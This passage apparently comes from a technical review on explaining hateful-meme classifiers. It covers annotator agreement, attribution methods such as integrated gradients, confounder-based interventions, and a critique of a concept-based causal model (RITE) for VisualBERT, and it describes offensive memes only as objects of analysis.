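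A defender could count the command's implication that the family doesn't belong here as the false claim, but then requiring a false claim would add nothing, because the presupposed context already contained that judgment. The Anne Frank meme causes a different problem, because what is false in it isn't what makes it hateful. Its writer presumably didn't smell gas, but the claim to smell it would be just as false over a picture of a kitchen, where it would be harmless.

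A meme can also have both features without being hateful. One that falsely accuses a rival football club's fans of cheating casts them as bad, but they aren't a protected group. So the account seems to work better as a description of many hateful memes than as a definition. It can still help testers choose what to change in a meme. According to the paper, replacing the Black child in the police meme with a white one would probably make it less hateful, even with the officer and the caption unchanged.

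The paper also tests a classifier, SHIELD, with separate modules for the two features. On the Hateful Memes dataset, the module that draws on a language model's social knowledge reached an accuracy of 79.3% alone and 79.4% with the context module, while the full classifier reached 80.1%. These results don't test the account, because the modules may not detect what their names suggest. They all learned from hatefulness labels, and the context module multiplies transformed vectors for the picture and the caption, which could help a classifier even if hateful memes presuppose nothing.

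### How far people agree

People tend to agree more on whether a meme is hateful than on what is wrong with it. Kmainasi and colleagues measured agreement on both questions. Mathias and colleagues compared judgments of the target with judgments of the attack. In *IRON-Meme*, Bollici, de Giorgis and colleagues (2026) had three students label political memes for which groups they depict, whether each group is "us" or "them", and what role it plays, such as villain or fool.

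| Source | Judgment | Agreement | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kmainasi and colleagues | Hateful or not | 0.91 | Cohen's kappa |
| | Type of attack | 0.75 | |
| Mathias and colleagues | Protected category | 0.77 | Krippendorff's alpha |
| | Type of attack | 0.66 | |
| Bollici and colleagues | "Us" or "them" | 0.79 | Jaccard index |
| | Groups depicted | 0.66 | |
| | Role of each group | 0.53 | |

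Alpha and kappa correct for chance agreement, but the Jaccard index doesn't. It divides the number of labels that two people share by the number that at least one of them chose, so it tends to fall when there are more labels to choose from. The figures are only comparable within each study, but each study's lowest figure in the table is for the question closest to what the meme does to its target. (Kmainasi and colleagues found even lower agreement, 0.67, on how to classify the memes that weren't hateful, for example as humor or sarcasm.) Bollici and colleagues suspect that judgments about roles depend more on assumptions about groups than on anything in the picture or text. They kept only labels on which at least two raters agreed, and dropped about a fifth of their 1,410 memes for lack of consensus.

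Shared training can raise agreement. In the study by Herrmann and colleagues, the two experts agreed with each other about tone and content at a kappa of 0.77 to 0.78, but with a trained non-expert only at 0.37 to 0.42. The annotators had held a session to align their interpretations, and the team then relabeled memes on which the experts had differed, which may have raised the experts' kappa.

How openly a meme shows its offence also matters. In *AnimalFarm* (2026), a study of AI-generated hateful images with anthropomorphic characters, two annotators gave the same label to 96% of the images. Alpha was only 0.56 because one label was much more common than the other, so the annotators would often have agreed by chance. They rarely disagreed about images with an explicit prop such as a noose. Most disagreements were about hints, such as a choice of color or a non-human character's clothes.

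Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024), in *Multi3Hate*, had people in five countries label the same 300 memes, translated into their own languages. The majority labels of two countries agreed on 74% of the memes on average, and those of the United States and India agreed on 67%. Random groups drawn from all five countries agreed with each other on about 79%. So nationality makes a difference, but much of the disagreement remains even between groups of mixed nationality.

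Only the German annotators considered the caption "just in time for new year in cologne" hate speech. It alludes to New Year's Eve 2015, when hundreds of people in Cologne reported sexual offences. The reports set off a dispute about refugees. Annotators elsewhere may not have known this, in which case their label reflects their knowledge rather than the meme's meaning.

Some disagreements have causes other than missing knowledge. Bui and colleagues asked seven people with ties to both the United States and India why the two countries' labels differed. About 54% of the reasons concerned social norms or sensitivity about minorities, and 31% concerned history, politics or stereotypes that don't exist in one of the countries. The seven were explaining other people's labels, so they could only infer the reasons for those labels.

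Whether such differences are errors depends on what the labels are for. *STEMTOX* (2025) cites a distinction between prescriptive annotation, which asks every annotator to apply one standard, and descriptive annotation, which records what different people believe. Under a common standard, an annotator who misses the allusion to Cologne has made a mistake. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of reclaimed language, treats disagreement as reflecting people's social position rather than as noise. That is plausible for reclaimed slurs, since the same word can be an insult from an outsider and a friendly greeting between members of the group.

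### The same label for different reasons

Annotators who give the same label may have different reasons for it. The clearest evidence comes from a task without memes, in which people decide whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) reports that annotators chose the same label but gave very different explanations in about 13% of its items. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) reports that similar reasoning predicts a shared label better than a shared label predicts similar reasoning.

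An annotator can also keep the same label but change the reason for it. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) had five annotators judge 170 items twice, once with a text and once with a picture as the evidence. In 391 cases, the annotator kept the label and the explanations were clear enough to compare. The reason changed in 157 of them. The researchers picked items for which the pattern of disagreement differed between text and picture, so the share would probably be lower in an ordinary sample.

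Marking the important words doesn't show whether someone chose a label for the right reason either. *LiTEx* (2025) shows that people can highlight the same words and still explain their label differently. In the Anne Frank meme, two people might both mark the girl and the word "oven", one because of the Holocaust and the other because they took the meme for a joke about women and kitchens.

### One reference reason or several

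HatReD gives a single reason for each meme and target group. This is reasonable if a definition of hate and the relevant facts determine what is wrong with a meme, since one accurate statement should then be enough. Reasons in a fixed pattern are also easy to compare.

But some memes are offensive in two separate ways, and either is a right reason for classifying the meme as offensive. For example, HatReD's reason for one meme about women is that it presents them as sexual objects and as good only for washing dishes. In the Anne Frank meme, by contrast, the girl and the gas are offensive only together, so a classifier that relies on just one of them doesn't have the right reason. A single sentence can join the parts with "and" in both cases, so it may not show this difference. A list of separate reasons could record that the first meme has two sufficient reasons and the second has one reason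 with two parts.

Several reasons can be acceptable, but not every reason that annotators give is. The person who took the Anne Frank meme for a joke about women would have the right label for the wrong reason. A reason belongs on the list if removing all the other listed reasons leaves the meme hateful, and removing this one as well makes it harmless. Where communities apply different standards, the list would also have to show which standard each reason belongs to.

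### How fine the list should be

The same classifier can be right for the right reason according to one list and right by accident according to another. Kanwar, Chauhan and colleagues (2025), in *What is Beneath Misogyny*, sorted 2,130 misogynous memes into four themes, and about half of them fell under "kitchen". A classifier trained on memes like these might call the Anne Frank meme hateful because it shows a girl and mentions an oven. Compare it with two others that give the same label:

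| Reason on the list | Depends on a girl and a kitchen word | Depends on any reference to the Holocaust | Depends on mockery of Holocaust victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Discrimination" | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| "Jews and the Holocaust" | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted |
| "Mockery of Holocaust victims" | Rejected | Rejected | Accepted |

All three labels are correct, but the number that count as right for the right reason falls from three to one as the concepts on the list become more specific. The concepts in the first two rows are too general, like "holocaust" on the list used with VisualBERT, so only the verdicts in the last row are correct.

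A coarse list also makes it easy to match the reference by luck. In the test set of Mathias and colleagues, 209 of the 480 hateful memes are labeled "dehumanizing". A program that always gave this reason, whatever the meme, would match the reference for 44% of these memes.

A list can also be too fine-grained. HatReD's written reason for the Anne Frank meme is that it downplays the burning of Jews, while Hee and colleagues mention the gas instead when they discuss the meme. The caption alludes to both. A classifier that relied on the girl and the smell of gas but not on the oven would fail a strict comparison with the written reason, even though it had detected a joke about the murder of Jews.

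## Finding what a decision depends on: attribution and intervention

A tester needs both a list of the right reasons for a meme and the factors the classifier's decision depends on. Researchers look for these factors in two ways. Attribution computes a score for each part of the unedited meme, while intervention changes part of the meme and runs the classifier again. Attribution takes less work because nobody has to edit the meme, but removing a high-scoring part may make no difference to the decision.

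### From slopes to integrated gradients

Let $F(x)$ be the probability that a classifier assigns to the label "offensive" for an input $x$, and let $x_i$ be one feature of that input, such as the brightness of a pixel. The simplest score is saliency, the size of the gradient:

$$S_i = \left|\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

The gradient $\partial F/\partial x_i$ measures how steeply the output $F$ changes when the feature $x_i$ changes slightly. A common variant, input times gradient, is $x_i \, \partial F/\partial x_i$. It estimates how much the output would fall if the feature were reduced to zero, assuming the slope stays constant.

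That assumption often fails. Suppose the output rises steadily from 0.1 to 0.9 as a feature goes from 0 to 0.5, and then stays flat. For a meme with the feature at 1, the slope is zero, so both scores are zero, even though removing the feature would lower the output by 0.8.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) dealt with this problem in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. Their method, integrated gradients, averages the slope along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$, such as a black picture with an empty caption, to the actual input:

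$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

In the example, the slope is 1.6 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the score is 0.8, which is correct. In practice, a program computes the gradient at a few dozen points and averages the results. A word enters a model like VisualBERT as a vector, so the word's score is the sum of the scores of the vector's components.

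Integrated gradients have a property called completeness, which means that the scores add up to the difference between the output for the meme and the output for the baseline:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = F(x) - F(x').$$

This follows from the chain rule. Multiplying each term under the integral by $x_i - x'_i$ and summing over all features gives the rate at which $F$ changes along the line. Integrating that rate gives the total change.

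The scores depend on the baseline. If the features are pixels and the baseline is black, then $x_i - x'_i$ is zero for every black pixel, so a skunk's black fur gets a score of zero even if the classifier relies on it.

DeepLIFT also compares the input with a baseline, but it passes the difference in output back through the network layer by layer, using differences in each unit's activation instead of gradients. SHAP scores use the Shapley value from game theory, which is a feature's average contribution over every possible order of adding the features. KernelSHAP estimates these values by fitting a weighted linear model to the classifier's outputs on many copies of the input, each with different features switched off. GradientSHAP averages gradients at random points between the input and several baselines, and DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT scores over several baselines.

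### When the score and the effect of removal differ

Let $a$ be 1 if the picture shows a skunk and 0 otherwise, and let $b$ be 1 if the caption is "love the way you smell today". Consider two imaginary classifiers. One needs both features to call the meme offensive, and the other accepts either:

$$F_{\text{both}} = 0.1 + 0.8\,ab, \qquad F_{\text{either}} = 0.1 + 0.8\,(a + b - ab).$$

Both give the skunk meme a probability of 0.9. With the baseline at $a = b = 0$, the scores come out as follows:

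| | Needs both | Accepts either |
|---|---|---|
| Output for the skunk meme | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Output with one feature removed | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Output with both removed | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Saliency of each feature | 0.8 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients for each feature | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Effect of removing one feature | 0.8 | 0 |

On the line from the baseline to the meme, $a$ and $b$ both equal $\alpha$. The slope with respect to $a$ is therefore $0.8\alpha$ for one classifier and $0.8(1-\alpha)$ for the other, and both average to 0.4. The exact Shapley values are also 0.4 for both $a$ and $b$ in both classifiers.

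The classifier that needs both features is right for the right reason, because it gives both confounders a 0.1 probability of being offensive. The classifier that accepts either feature would call both the roses meme and the remark about skunks offensive. Integrated gradients can't distinguish the two classifiers. Saliency matches the effect of removal here only because each formula is linear in each feature taken alone. In the earlier example with the flat slope, the formula isn't linear and the two don't match.

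The mismatch comes from completeness, which requires the scores to add up to 0.8. The effects of removing one feature at a time add up to 1.6 for one classifier and zero for the other, so no method with this property could give the effects of removal in either case. Its scores divide the difference between the meme and the baseline among the features, which doesn't measure what would happen if the skunk were removed.

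### Themes that no part of the meme names

Even a better attribution formula would score only the words and image regions in a meme, so it couldn't name a theme that the meme only implies. *SEMANTIFY* (Bandyopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which integrated gradients pick out "Mexican", "child" and "good" for a meme whose hidden theme is racism. Even if these scores are accurate, a classifier that detected the racism could produce the same scores as one that treats any mention of Mexicans as offensive.

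Their alternative, also called Semantify, takes keywords from the vocabulary of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. A small network first combines the picture and the caption into one vector $m$ and predicts a label. GPT-2 then receives the caption, an automatic description of the picture, a version of $m$, the predicted label and the words "This meme is", and learns to continue with "offensive" or "normal". To find keywords for a meme, the system applies four filters:

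1. It keeps the words that GPT-2 ranks as the likeliest continuations, between 500 and 3,500 of them.
2. It keeps a word with vector $e$ only if $|e \cdot \nabla_m \hat y| \le \epsilon$, where $\hat y$ is the prediction and $\epsilon$ is small, for example 0.1.
3. It keeps the 20 words closest to the picture according to CLIP, a model that represents pictures and texts as comparable vectors.
4. It feeds each remaining word back into the model as additional text, drops the word if the predicted class changes, and keeps the four likeliest of the rest.

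For the meme about the Mexican child, this produces "racism", "slavery", "refugees" and "racist". These words describe the theme better, but it is doubtful that the label depends on them. The second filter keeps words for which the product is close to zero, so moving $m$ slightly toward the word would hardly change the prediction. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues want such words for variety, and they use a theorem to argue that the words align with the gradient after a small step. But the theorem assumes that the prediction is a strongly convex function of $m$. A probability can't be strongly convex over the whole vector space, because strongly convex functions grow without limit and a probability can't exceed 1.

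The fourth filter has a simpler weakness. It adds words instead of removing them, so a word with no influence on the label would easily pass. The check on the finished keywords has the same weakness. Adding them to the input left the class unchanged in 97% of cases and raised its probability in 86%, with an average increase of 0.06 over all cases. So the keywords agree with the label, but the model may have reached it without them.

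Bandyopadhyay and colleagues also measured simulatability, which is how well an observer can predict the classifier's output from the explanation. Their observer was a second model, which reached an F1 of 79% from the meme alone. Adding keywords from integrated gradients left the F1 at 79%, while adding Semantify's keywords raised it to up to 85%. Five people also rated the keywords for 200 memes, giving Semantify 3.32 out of 5 for relevance and integrated gradients 2.51. Three of the five had co-written the paper, and such ratings measure only how plausible the keywords seem to people.

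The keywords may still be useful as hypotheses. The classifier called a harmless joke about Hitler offensive, and its keywords included "holocaust" and "hitler". Bandyopadhyay and colleagues conclude that Hitler's face caused the error. One could check this by replacing the face in the picture with someone else's and running the classifier again.

### Changing the picture or the caption

Benign confounders are ready-made experiments of this type. Let $T_1$ and $I_1$ be the caption and picture of a hateful meme, and $T_0$ and $I_0$ their harmless replacements. The two confounders then give one effect for each modality:

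$$\text{picture: } F(T_1, I_1) - F(T_1, I_0), \qquad \text{caption: } F(T_1, I_1) - F(T_0, I_1).$$

A medical researcher can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it, so they have to compare groups of patients. The difference between the average outcomes with and without treatment is called the average treatment effect. A classifier is easier to test, because anyone who has the model can run it on the same meme with and without a change.

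Miyanishi and Nguyen (2024), in *Causal Intersectionality and Dual Form of Gradient Descent for Multimodal Analysis*, treat the detection of hateful memes as the estimation of such an effect. They borrow the idea of intersectionality, according to which the disadvantage of belonging to two groups can differ from the sum of the separate disadvantages. In a hateful meme, the picture and the caption play the part of the two groups. Their measure subtracts the outputs for both confounders from the output for the hateful meme:

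$$\mathrm{miATE} = F(T_1, I_1) - F(T_1, I_0) - F(T_0, I_1),$$

with each term averaged over many memes.

This comes to 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.7 for the imaginary classifier that needs both features and −0.9 for the one that accepts either, so the measure separates two classifiers that integrated gradients can't. But it doesn't separate three others, which all score −0.1: a text-only classifier that gives the compliment 0.9 and everything else 0.1, one that responds only to the skunk, and one that gives every meme 0.1. Adding the output for a meme with both parts replaced, $F(T_0, I_0)$, would turn the formula into the usual measure of interaction, and all three would then score zero. Finding out which modality a classifier uses still requires the two separate effects, which for the text-only classifier are 0 for the picture and 0.8 for the caption.

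Miyanishi and Nguyen found 162 suitable hateful memes, mainly in the development set of the Hateful Memes data. Most had only one of the two confounders, 78 with a new picture and 84 with a new caption. To replace the missing one, they used three randomly chosen pictures or captions per meme, 486 in all. They then ran VisualBERT and two similar models, Oscar and UNITER, and computed the effect separately for memes with an original image confounder and those with an original text confounder.

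VisualBERT showed the largest gap between the two groups, which Miyanishi and Nguyen interpret as a bias toward text. The gap alone is hard to interpret because the paper defines "org. text" in opposite ways. In the description of the method, it is the group with original image confounders, but under the results chart, it is the group with original text confounders. The effects appear only in that chart.

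They also have some evidence from attribution. They applied integrated gradients to the models' self-attention weights and sorted the scores into those within the text, within the picture and between the two. The unsorted scores showed no significant difference between the models, but in the sorted scores VisualBERT stood out for connections involving text, and it stood out more when they replaced its encoder with one pretrained on text alone.

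Miyanishi and Nguyen also trained a separate statistical model to predict the effects from these attribution scores. Its AUROC was 0.94 for VisualBERT, 0.74 for UNITER and 0.61 for Oscar, not far above chance. So attribution may predict the effects of changing the input fairly well in one model and barely at all in another.

In a second experiment, Llama-2, a language model from Meta, received descriptions of the pictures and had to pick out the hateful meme when it was presented together with its confounders. It was right in 46% of cases without examples and in 64% with four examples. This task differs from ordinary classification because comparing the versions side by side gives the model a strong hint about which detail matters.

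### Which modality do classifiers rely on?

The finding about VisualBERT agrees with what Das and colleagues reported about most of the multimodal baselines of 2020. *On Explaining Multimodal Hateful Meme Detection Models* (Hee, Lee and Chong, 2022) had concluded the opposite, that the picture contributed more. Miyanishi and Nguyen mention that study among those whose attribution methods did not account for modality.

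A more common approach is to train one classifier on captions alone and another on pictures alone. Sharma and Patil (2026), in *Small Cues, Big Consequences*, did this with CLIP on several datasets, including PrideMM (memes about the LGBTQ+ movement), HarMeme (memes about COVID-19) and their own MemeCF. The last column shows the accuracy of their full system, which uses both modalities:

| Dataset | Caption only | Picture only | Both |
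|---|---|---|---|
| PrideMM | 69.9% | 62.7% | 76.9% |
| HarMeme | 75.8% | 74.2% | 88.0% |
| MemeCF, hate | 59.4% | 58.6% | 71.4% |

PrideMM is the only dataset where the gap between caption and picture is larger than the variation between training runs. *MemeTAG*, by the same two researchers, reports the reverse on that dataset, with the picture-only version of CLIP consistently ahead. Differences in the training set-up might explain this. *What Makes Multimodal Meme Classification Reliable?* (Sharma and Patil, 2026) is a controlled study of modality reliance, the choice of encoder, and how picture and text are combined.

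The results also vary between languages. For Nepali memes, *MEME-Fusion@CHiPSAL 2026* (2026) reports a macro-F1 of 0.65 from text, 0.55 from pictures and 0.68 from both. In *Do Images really do the Talking?* (2021), none of the multimodal models for Tamil troll memes did better than a text-only model, though the test pictures differed in type from the training pictures. In *MemeCLIP* (2024), by contrast, single-modality models generally did worse than any multimodal model on PrideMM and HarMeme.

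None of these comparisons measures how much a classifier relies on the captions or the pictures. A caption-only classifier with 70% accuracy shows how much information about the labels the captions contain. A classifier that receives both might still use the pictures for most of its correct labels, or it might ignore them. Finding out requires removing part of that same classifier's input. *Robust Harmful Meme Detection under Missing Modalities* (2026) studies memes whose text is unavailable, and reports a method that depends less on text and performs better when it is missing.

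Confounders would be a more direct test if researchers scored pairs instead of single memes. A caption-only classifier would then score zero, instead of 50%, on pairs of a hateful meme and its image confounder. Koushik and colleagues report that their system, TRACE, makes fewer errors on confounders, and they show two memes with the same template, one hateful and one harmless, that it labels correctly. They also show a hateful meme that TRACE missed, probably because the guns that made it threatening were small. These examples help explain how the system can succeed or fail, but counting the pairs it labels correctly would show how often it does.

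### A collection of described edits

Confounders exist only for some of the memes in one dataset. Sharma and Patil built MemeCF to cover more. It contains 9,895 memes from six existing collections, labeled for hate, harm or sarcasm, and describes a small edit to each meme that should reverse its label. GPT-5.5 proposed the labels and edits, three other models judged them, and people reviewed what was left.

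In one meme, the caption "shoot them" appears over boys holding video game controllers, and the edit replaces the controllers with real guns. In another, someone rips up a study guide after failing a test, and the edit replaces the study guide with a Quran. Testing whether a correct "not offensive" classification was right for the right reason requires edits like these, which make harmless memes harmful. The original benchmark has no edits in this direction, although one can read a confounder pair in reverse, from the harmless meme to the harmful one.

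About 76% of the edits change only the text, 19% only the picture and 5% both. Among the memes labeled for hate, 85% of the edits are text edits. These figures describe the memes and don't show whether classifiers rely mostly on text. They may not even show that the offence is mostly in the text, since it may be easier for a language model to propose a new word than a new object in a picture.

The edits also exist only as descriptions. The accuracy figures for MemeCF come from the original memes, so a classifier could score high and still be right by accident. Testing for this would require making the edits and running the classifiers on the edited memes.

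### Problems with edited memes

The most drastic edit is to delete the picture or the caption. This leaves a caption on a blank rectangle or a photograph without a caption, and a classifier trained on complete memes may respond to how unusual the input is. Random replacements, like those of Miyanishi and Nguyen, avoid the blank but can pair a picture with an unrelated caption. The original confounders are better in this respect because Kiela and colleagues rebuilt both the hateful memes and their confounders with stock photographs.

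Even a natural-looking edit can change several things at once. Replacing the skunk with roses removes the smell, but it also removes an animal, a lot of black and white, and perhaps a patch of grass. If the label changes, any of these could be the cause. More edits help separate them. Swapping in a different photograph of a skunk should not change the label, but swapping in one of a black and white cat should.

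An edit can also remove too little when a meme has two offensive cues. One meme in MemeCF combines the phrase "Chinese virus" with a stereotyped hat on Donald Trump's head. Sharma and Patil change both because changing only one would leave the other in place.

Averages can hide differences between memes. Suppose the average effect of the picture over 100 hateful memes is 0.4. The effect could be 0.4 for every meme, or 0.8 for 50 of them and zero for the rest, in which case the picture made no difference to half the outputs. Positive and negative effects can also cancel out. An average is therefore useful for comparing models, but it can't establish that the classifier was right for the right reason about a particular meme. That requires measuring the effect for that meme, preferably with more than one replacement for the picture.

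Some offending factors are hard to edit. In the meme about the Mexican child, no single word or region carries the racism, so a tester would have to guess which changes remove it, and each change would also remove other things. The tester could instead leave the meme unchanged and remove the concept of racism from the vector inside the model.

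## A causal model of the concepts behind a verdict

To remove racism from a vector inside the classifier, a tester has to know which part of the vector represents racism. Nobody knows this for an ordinary VisualBERT, because the numbers in the vector $h$ aren't labelled with concepts. In *Seeing Through VisualBERT*, Bandyopadhyay, Hasanuzzaman and Ekbal avoid the problem by giving the classifier an additional input made up of named concepts and training it to depend on that input. They then remove one concept at a time to see how much the output changes.

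Other researchers had removed information from the internal vectors of language models with techniques called CausaLM and Amnesic Probing. Researchers can use them to answer general questions, such as whether adjectives matter for judging the sentiment of a text. Bandyopadhyay, Hasanuzzaman and Ekbal wanted an answer for each meme, such as whether the model classifies it as offensive because of the concept "holocaust".

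### The causal diagram

Their starting point is a structural causal model. This is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, together with a function for each variable that computes it from its causes. To intervene on a variable, one sets its value by hand and leaves all the other functions alone. The diagram for memes has these arrows:

$$(c_1, \dots, c_{18}) \to L, \qquad \big((t,v),\, L\big) \to I \to y .$$

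Each $c_i$ is a vector for one concept, and $L$ is the mixture of all 18. The caption is $t$ and the picture is $v$. VisualBERT combines them with $L$ into an internal vector $I$, from which a small network computes the output $y$. The full diagram also has arrows from the caption and picture to the concepts, since a meme's themes depend on its content. Intervening on a concept removes the arrows into it.

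The diagram describes only the classifier. The path of arrows from the "racism" vector to the output means that the model uses this vector, not that racism makes the meme offensive.

### Eighteen concepts

Three postgraduate students who had worked on earlier datasets each went through the memes and listed the concepts in them, such as terrorism, the Holocaust and racism. They added a concept only if it wasn't already on their list. When a theme closely resembled one they had already listed, they were supposed to discuss it and consult dictionaries.

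The researchers then chose one of the three lists by its total similarity to the memes,

$$\sum_{j}\sum_{i} r(c_i)\cdot\big(r(T_j)\odot r(V_j)\big),$$

where $r$ stands for the vector that CLIP assigns to a concept, a caption $T_j$ or a picture $V_j$, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors number by number. Because this is a sum and not an average, a longer list will tend to win if most of the similarities are positive, even if its extra concepts add little. The winning list, with the number of memes for each concept, was:

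| Concept | Memes | Concept | Memes | Concept | Memes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| funny | 3,000 | racism | 405 | white supremacy | 205 |
| indecency | 831 | misogynistic | 381 | gore | 178 |
| holocaust | 535 | violence | 360 | adult | 172 |
| nazism | 510 | anti-muslim | 345 | immoral | 151 |
| extremism | 431 | genocide | 292 | politics | 122 |
| immigration | 430 | terrorism | 276 | international relations | 88 |

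Some concepts, such as "holocaust", "nazism" and "genocide", overlap despite the rule against redundant ones. The annotators also seem to have used some concepts sparingly. "Racism" accounts for only 7% of the tags other than "funny", but when Kiela and colleagues sorted the hateful memes in the official development set, they found that 47.1% attacked people for their race or ethnicity and 39.3% for their religion. The categories differ, and annotators may have preferred "holocaust" or "immigration" where "racism" would also have fitted. Still, the absence of a tag is weak evidence that a concept is irrelevant to a meme.

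Annotators who saw the labels gave "funny" to the harmless memes, so this tag mostly restates the label.

### How the model mixes the concepts

Every meme gets all 18 concepts, but in different proportions. The mixture is

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{18} \big(w_d^i + w_s^i\big)\, c_i ,$$

where the static weight $w_s^i$ is the same for every meme and the dynamic weight $w_d^i$ depends on the caption. The model computes the dynamic weights by a procedure called dynamic routing:

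1. It compares each word vector $t_j$ with each concept vector by their dot product, $p_{ij} = t_j \cdot c_i$.
2. It turns these numbers into shares $b_{ij}$ between 0 and 1 with the softmax function, so that the concepts compete for each word. (The printed formula has the summation index in the place of the word, but the sum runs up to the number of concepts.)
3. It transforms each word vector with a learned weight, $t_{ij} = W_{ij} t_j$, and averages the results over the $M$ words of the caption: $s_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_j b_{ij} t_{ij}$.
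4. It converts the length of $s_i$ into the weight

$$w_d^i = \frac{\lVert s_i\rVert^2}{1+\lVert s_i\rVert^2}.$$

A length of 0.1 gives a weight of about 0.01, a length of 1 gives 0.5, and a length of 3 gives 0.9.

The mixture of concepts doesn't depend on the picture, so a hateful meme and its image confounder get exactly the same mixture. For the meme with Anne Frank and the smell of gas, the weight of "holocaust" would stay the same if the picture showed a kitchen. VisualBERT receives the picture separately and could still label the two memes differently, but the part of the model that is supposed to represent what a meme implies can't detect an implication that arises from the picture and the caption together.

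The annotators' tags don't affect the weights either. Training rewards correct labels, but not a high weight for "racism" on memes that people tagged as racist. The vector called "racism" may therefore come to serve some other purpose and keep its name.

### RITE, with a worked example

To remove concept $i$ from the mixture, one sets its weight to zero. This leaves $L^{-i} = L - w_i c_i$, where $w_i$ is the sum of the two weights. The caption, the picture and the other concepts stay the same. The representation-based individual treatment effect, or RITE, is the resulting change in probability:

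$$\mathrm{RITE}_i = \Big|\,\phi\big(f((t,v),\,L^{-i})\big) - \phi\big(f((t,v),\,L)\big)\Big| .$$

Here $f$ is VisualBERT and $\phi$ is the small network on top of it.

Consider an imaginary model with three concepts, each a vector of two numbers. For a certain meme, the weights and vectors are 0.8 and (2, 0) for "holocaust", 0.3 and (0, 1) for "misogynistic", and 0.25 and (−1, −1) for "funny". The mixture is

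$$L = 0.8\,(2,0) + 0.3\,(0,1) + 0.25\,(-1,-1) = (1.35,\ 0.05).$$

Suppose the caption and picture contribute −0.4 to a score $z$, the two numbers in $L$ are added to it, and the probability of "offensive" is $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Then $z = 1.0$ and the probability is 0.73. Removing one concept at a time gives:

| Concept removed | Remaining mixture | $z$ | Probability | RITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1.35, 0.05) | 1.0 | 0.73 | – |
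| "holocaust" | (−0.25, 0.05) | −0.6 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| "misogynistic" | (1.35, −0.25) | 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| "funny" | (1.60, 0.30) | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.09 |

With a threshold of 0.5, only removing "holocaust" changes the label. "Funny" has a higher RITE than "misogynistic", although removing "funny" makes the model more confident that the meme is offensive. A concept that counts against a label can't be the reason for it, so a tester should keep the sign of the change, which RITE discards.

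The researchers rank the concepts by RITE and examine the first five. Every meme has a top five, even if the largest effect is 0.001 and none of the concepts is a decision factor. RITE also removes only one concept at a time, so it can miss concepts inside the model that can substitute for each other, as the skunk and the compliment do for a classifier that accepts either. If the output would stay high with either "holocaust" or "nazism" in the mixture, each has a RITE of zero.

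Integrated gradients can also produce RITE, with its sign, when computed for a single concept with a zero vector as the baseline and everything else fixed. By completeness, the scores then add up to the change in output from adding that concept. In the experiments, however, the attribution methods treated the whole set of concepts as one input, so the scores divided a joint effect among 18 concepts and the rankings could differ from RITE's.

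### Training the model to need the concepts

A caption and a picture usually contain enough information to classify a meme, so a model given the concept mixture as an extra input could ignore it. All RITE scores would then be close to zero. To prevent this, the method runs VisualBERT twice on each meme, with and without the concept mixture, to produce the vectors $\hat m$ and $m$, respectively. One small network, the actual classifier, learns to predict the label from $\hat m$. Two others try to predict the label from $m$ alone and from $L$ alone.

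A gradient reversal layer sits between these two networks and the rest of the model. It passes values forward unchanged but flips the sign of the gradient during backpropagation. The two networks therefore learn to predict the label as well as they can, while the layers that produce $m$ and $L$ learn to make this as hard as possible. Ideally, neither $m$ nor $L$ contains any information about the label, but the two inputs together determine it.

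An example with coins shows that this is possible. Let $m$ and $L$ be independent fair coin flips, and let the meme be offensive exactly when they differ. Neither flip alone helps predict the label, but together they determine it, so the model can be forced to need $L$. However, this requires little of the concepts, because $L$ works here like the key to a code, and its two values don't have to mean anything.

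The paper gives no figures for how well the trained model can classify memes from $m$ or $L$ alone. Such figures would show how far the adversarial training succeeded.

### Removing what other concepts reveal

Related concepts cause another difficulty. If "nazism" stays in the mixture after the removal of "holocaust", the model may still be able to infer most of what was removed. The researchers call their remedy de-confounding. They assume that some matrix $\bar W$ can reconstruct each missing concept from the rest of the mixture, $\bar W L^{-i} = c_i$, and they train a network to learn it. Then they compute a nullspace projection, a matrix $P$ with the property that $\bar W P x = 0$ for every vector $x$. Finally they replace every concept vector $c_i$ with $P c_i$. The new mixture without concept $i$ is $P L^{-i}$, and

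$$\bar W \big(P L^{-i}\big) = 0,$$

so $\bar W$ can no longer reconstruct anything.

This proves that one particular matrix fails after the projection, but a different matrix might still recover the missing concept from the new vectors. Iterative nullspace projection, the technique that inspired this step, repeats the procedure for that reason, but the paper describes a single round.

The projection may also remove too much. For example, two unrelated concepts might have vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with a weight of 1. Without the first, the mixture is (0, 1), and without the second it is (1, 0). To reconstruct the missing concept, $\bar W$ has to swap the two numbers in each vector. A swap turns only (0, 0) into zero, so $P$ must delete both concepts entirely.

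The concepts in this example have nothing in common. $\bar W$ can reconstruct the missing one because the list is fixed, so the remaining concepts determine which one is missing. The same is true for 17 concepts out of 18. In practice the weights vary between memes, so no single matrix can be exact, and part of each vector survives. But the proof doesn't show which part survives, or whether it is still related to the concept's name.

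To support de-confounding, the researchers compare average RITE scores with and without it. Without it, the averages differed widely, and certain concepts ranked near the top whatever the meme was. With it, all concepts had similar averages and spreads. The researchers take this as a sign that the model has no bias toward particular concepts, but it could also mean that the projection removed much of what distinguished them. The concepts differ greatly in frequency, and "funny" is not an offence, so a model that used them according to their meanings would probably depend on some more than others.

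### An F1 score from a random split

The researchers randomly split the 8,500 training memes from the Hateful Memes dataset into 7,840 for training and 660 for testing. The modified classifier reached an F1 of 70.36% on the test set. The researchers conclude that it works well and outperforms some of the models that Kiela and colleagues tested.

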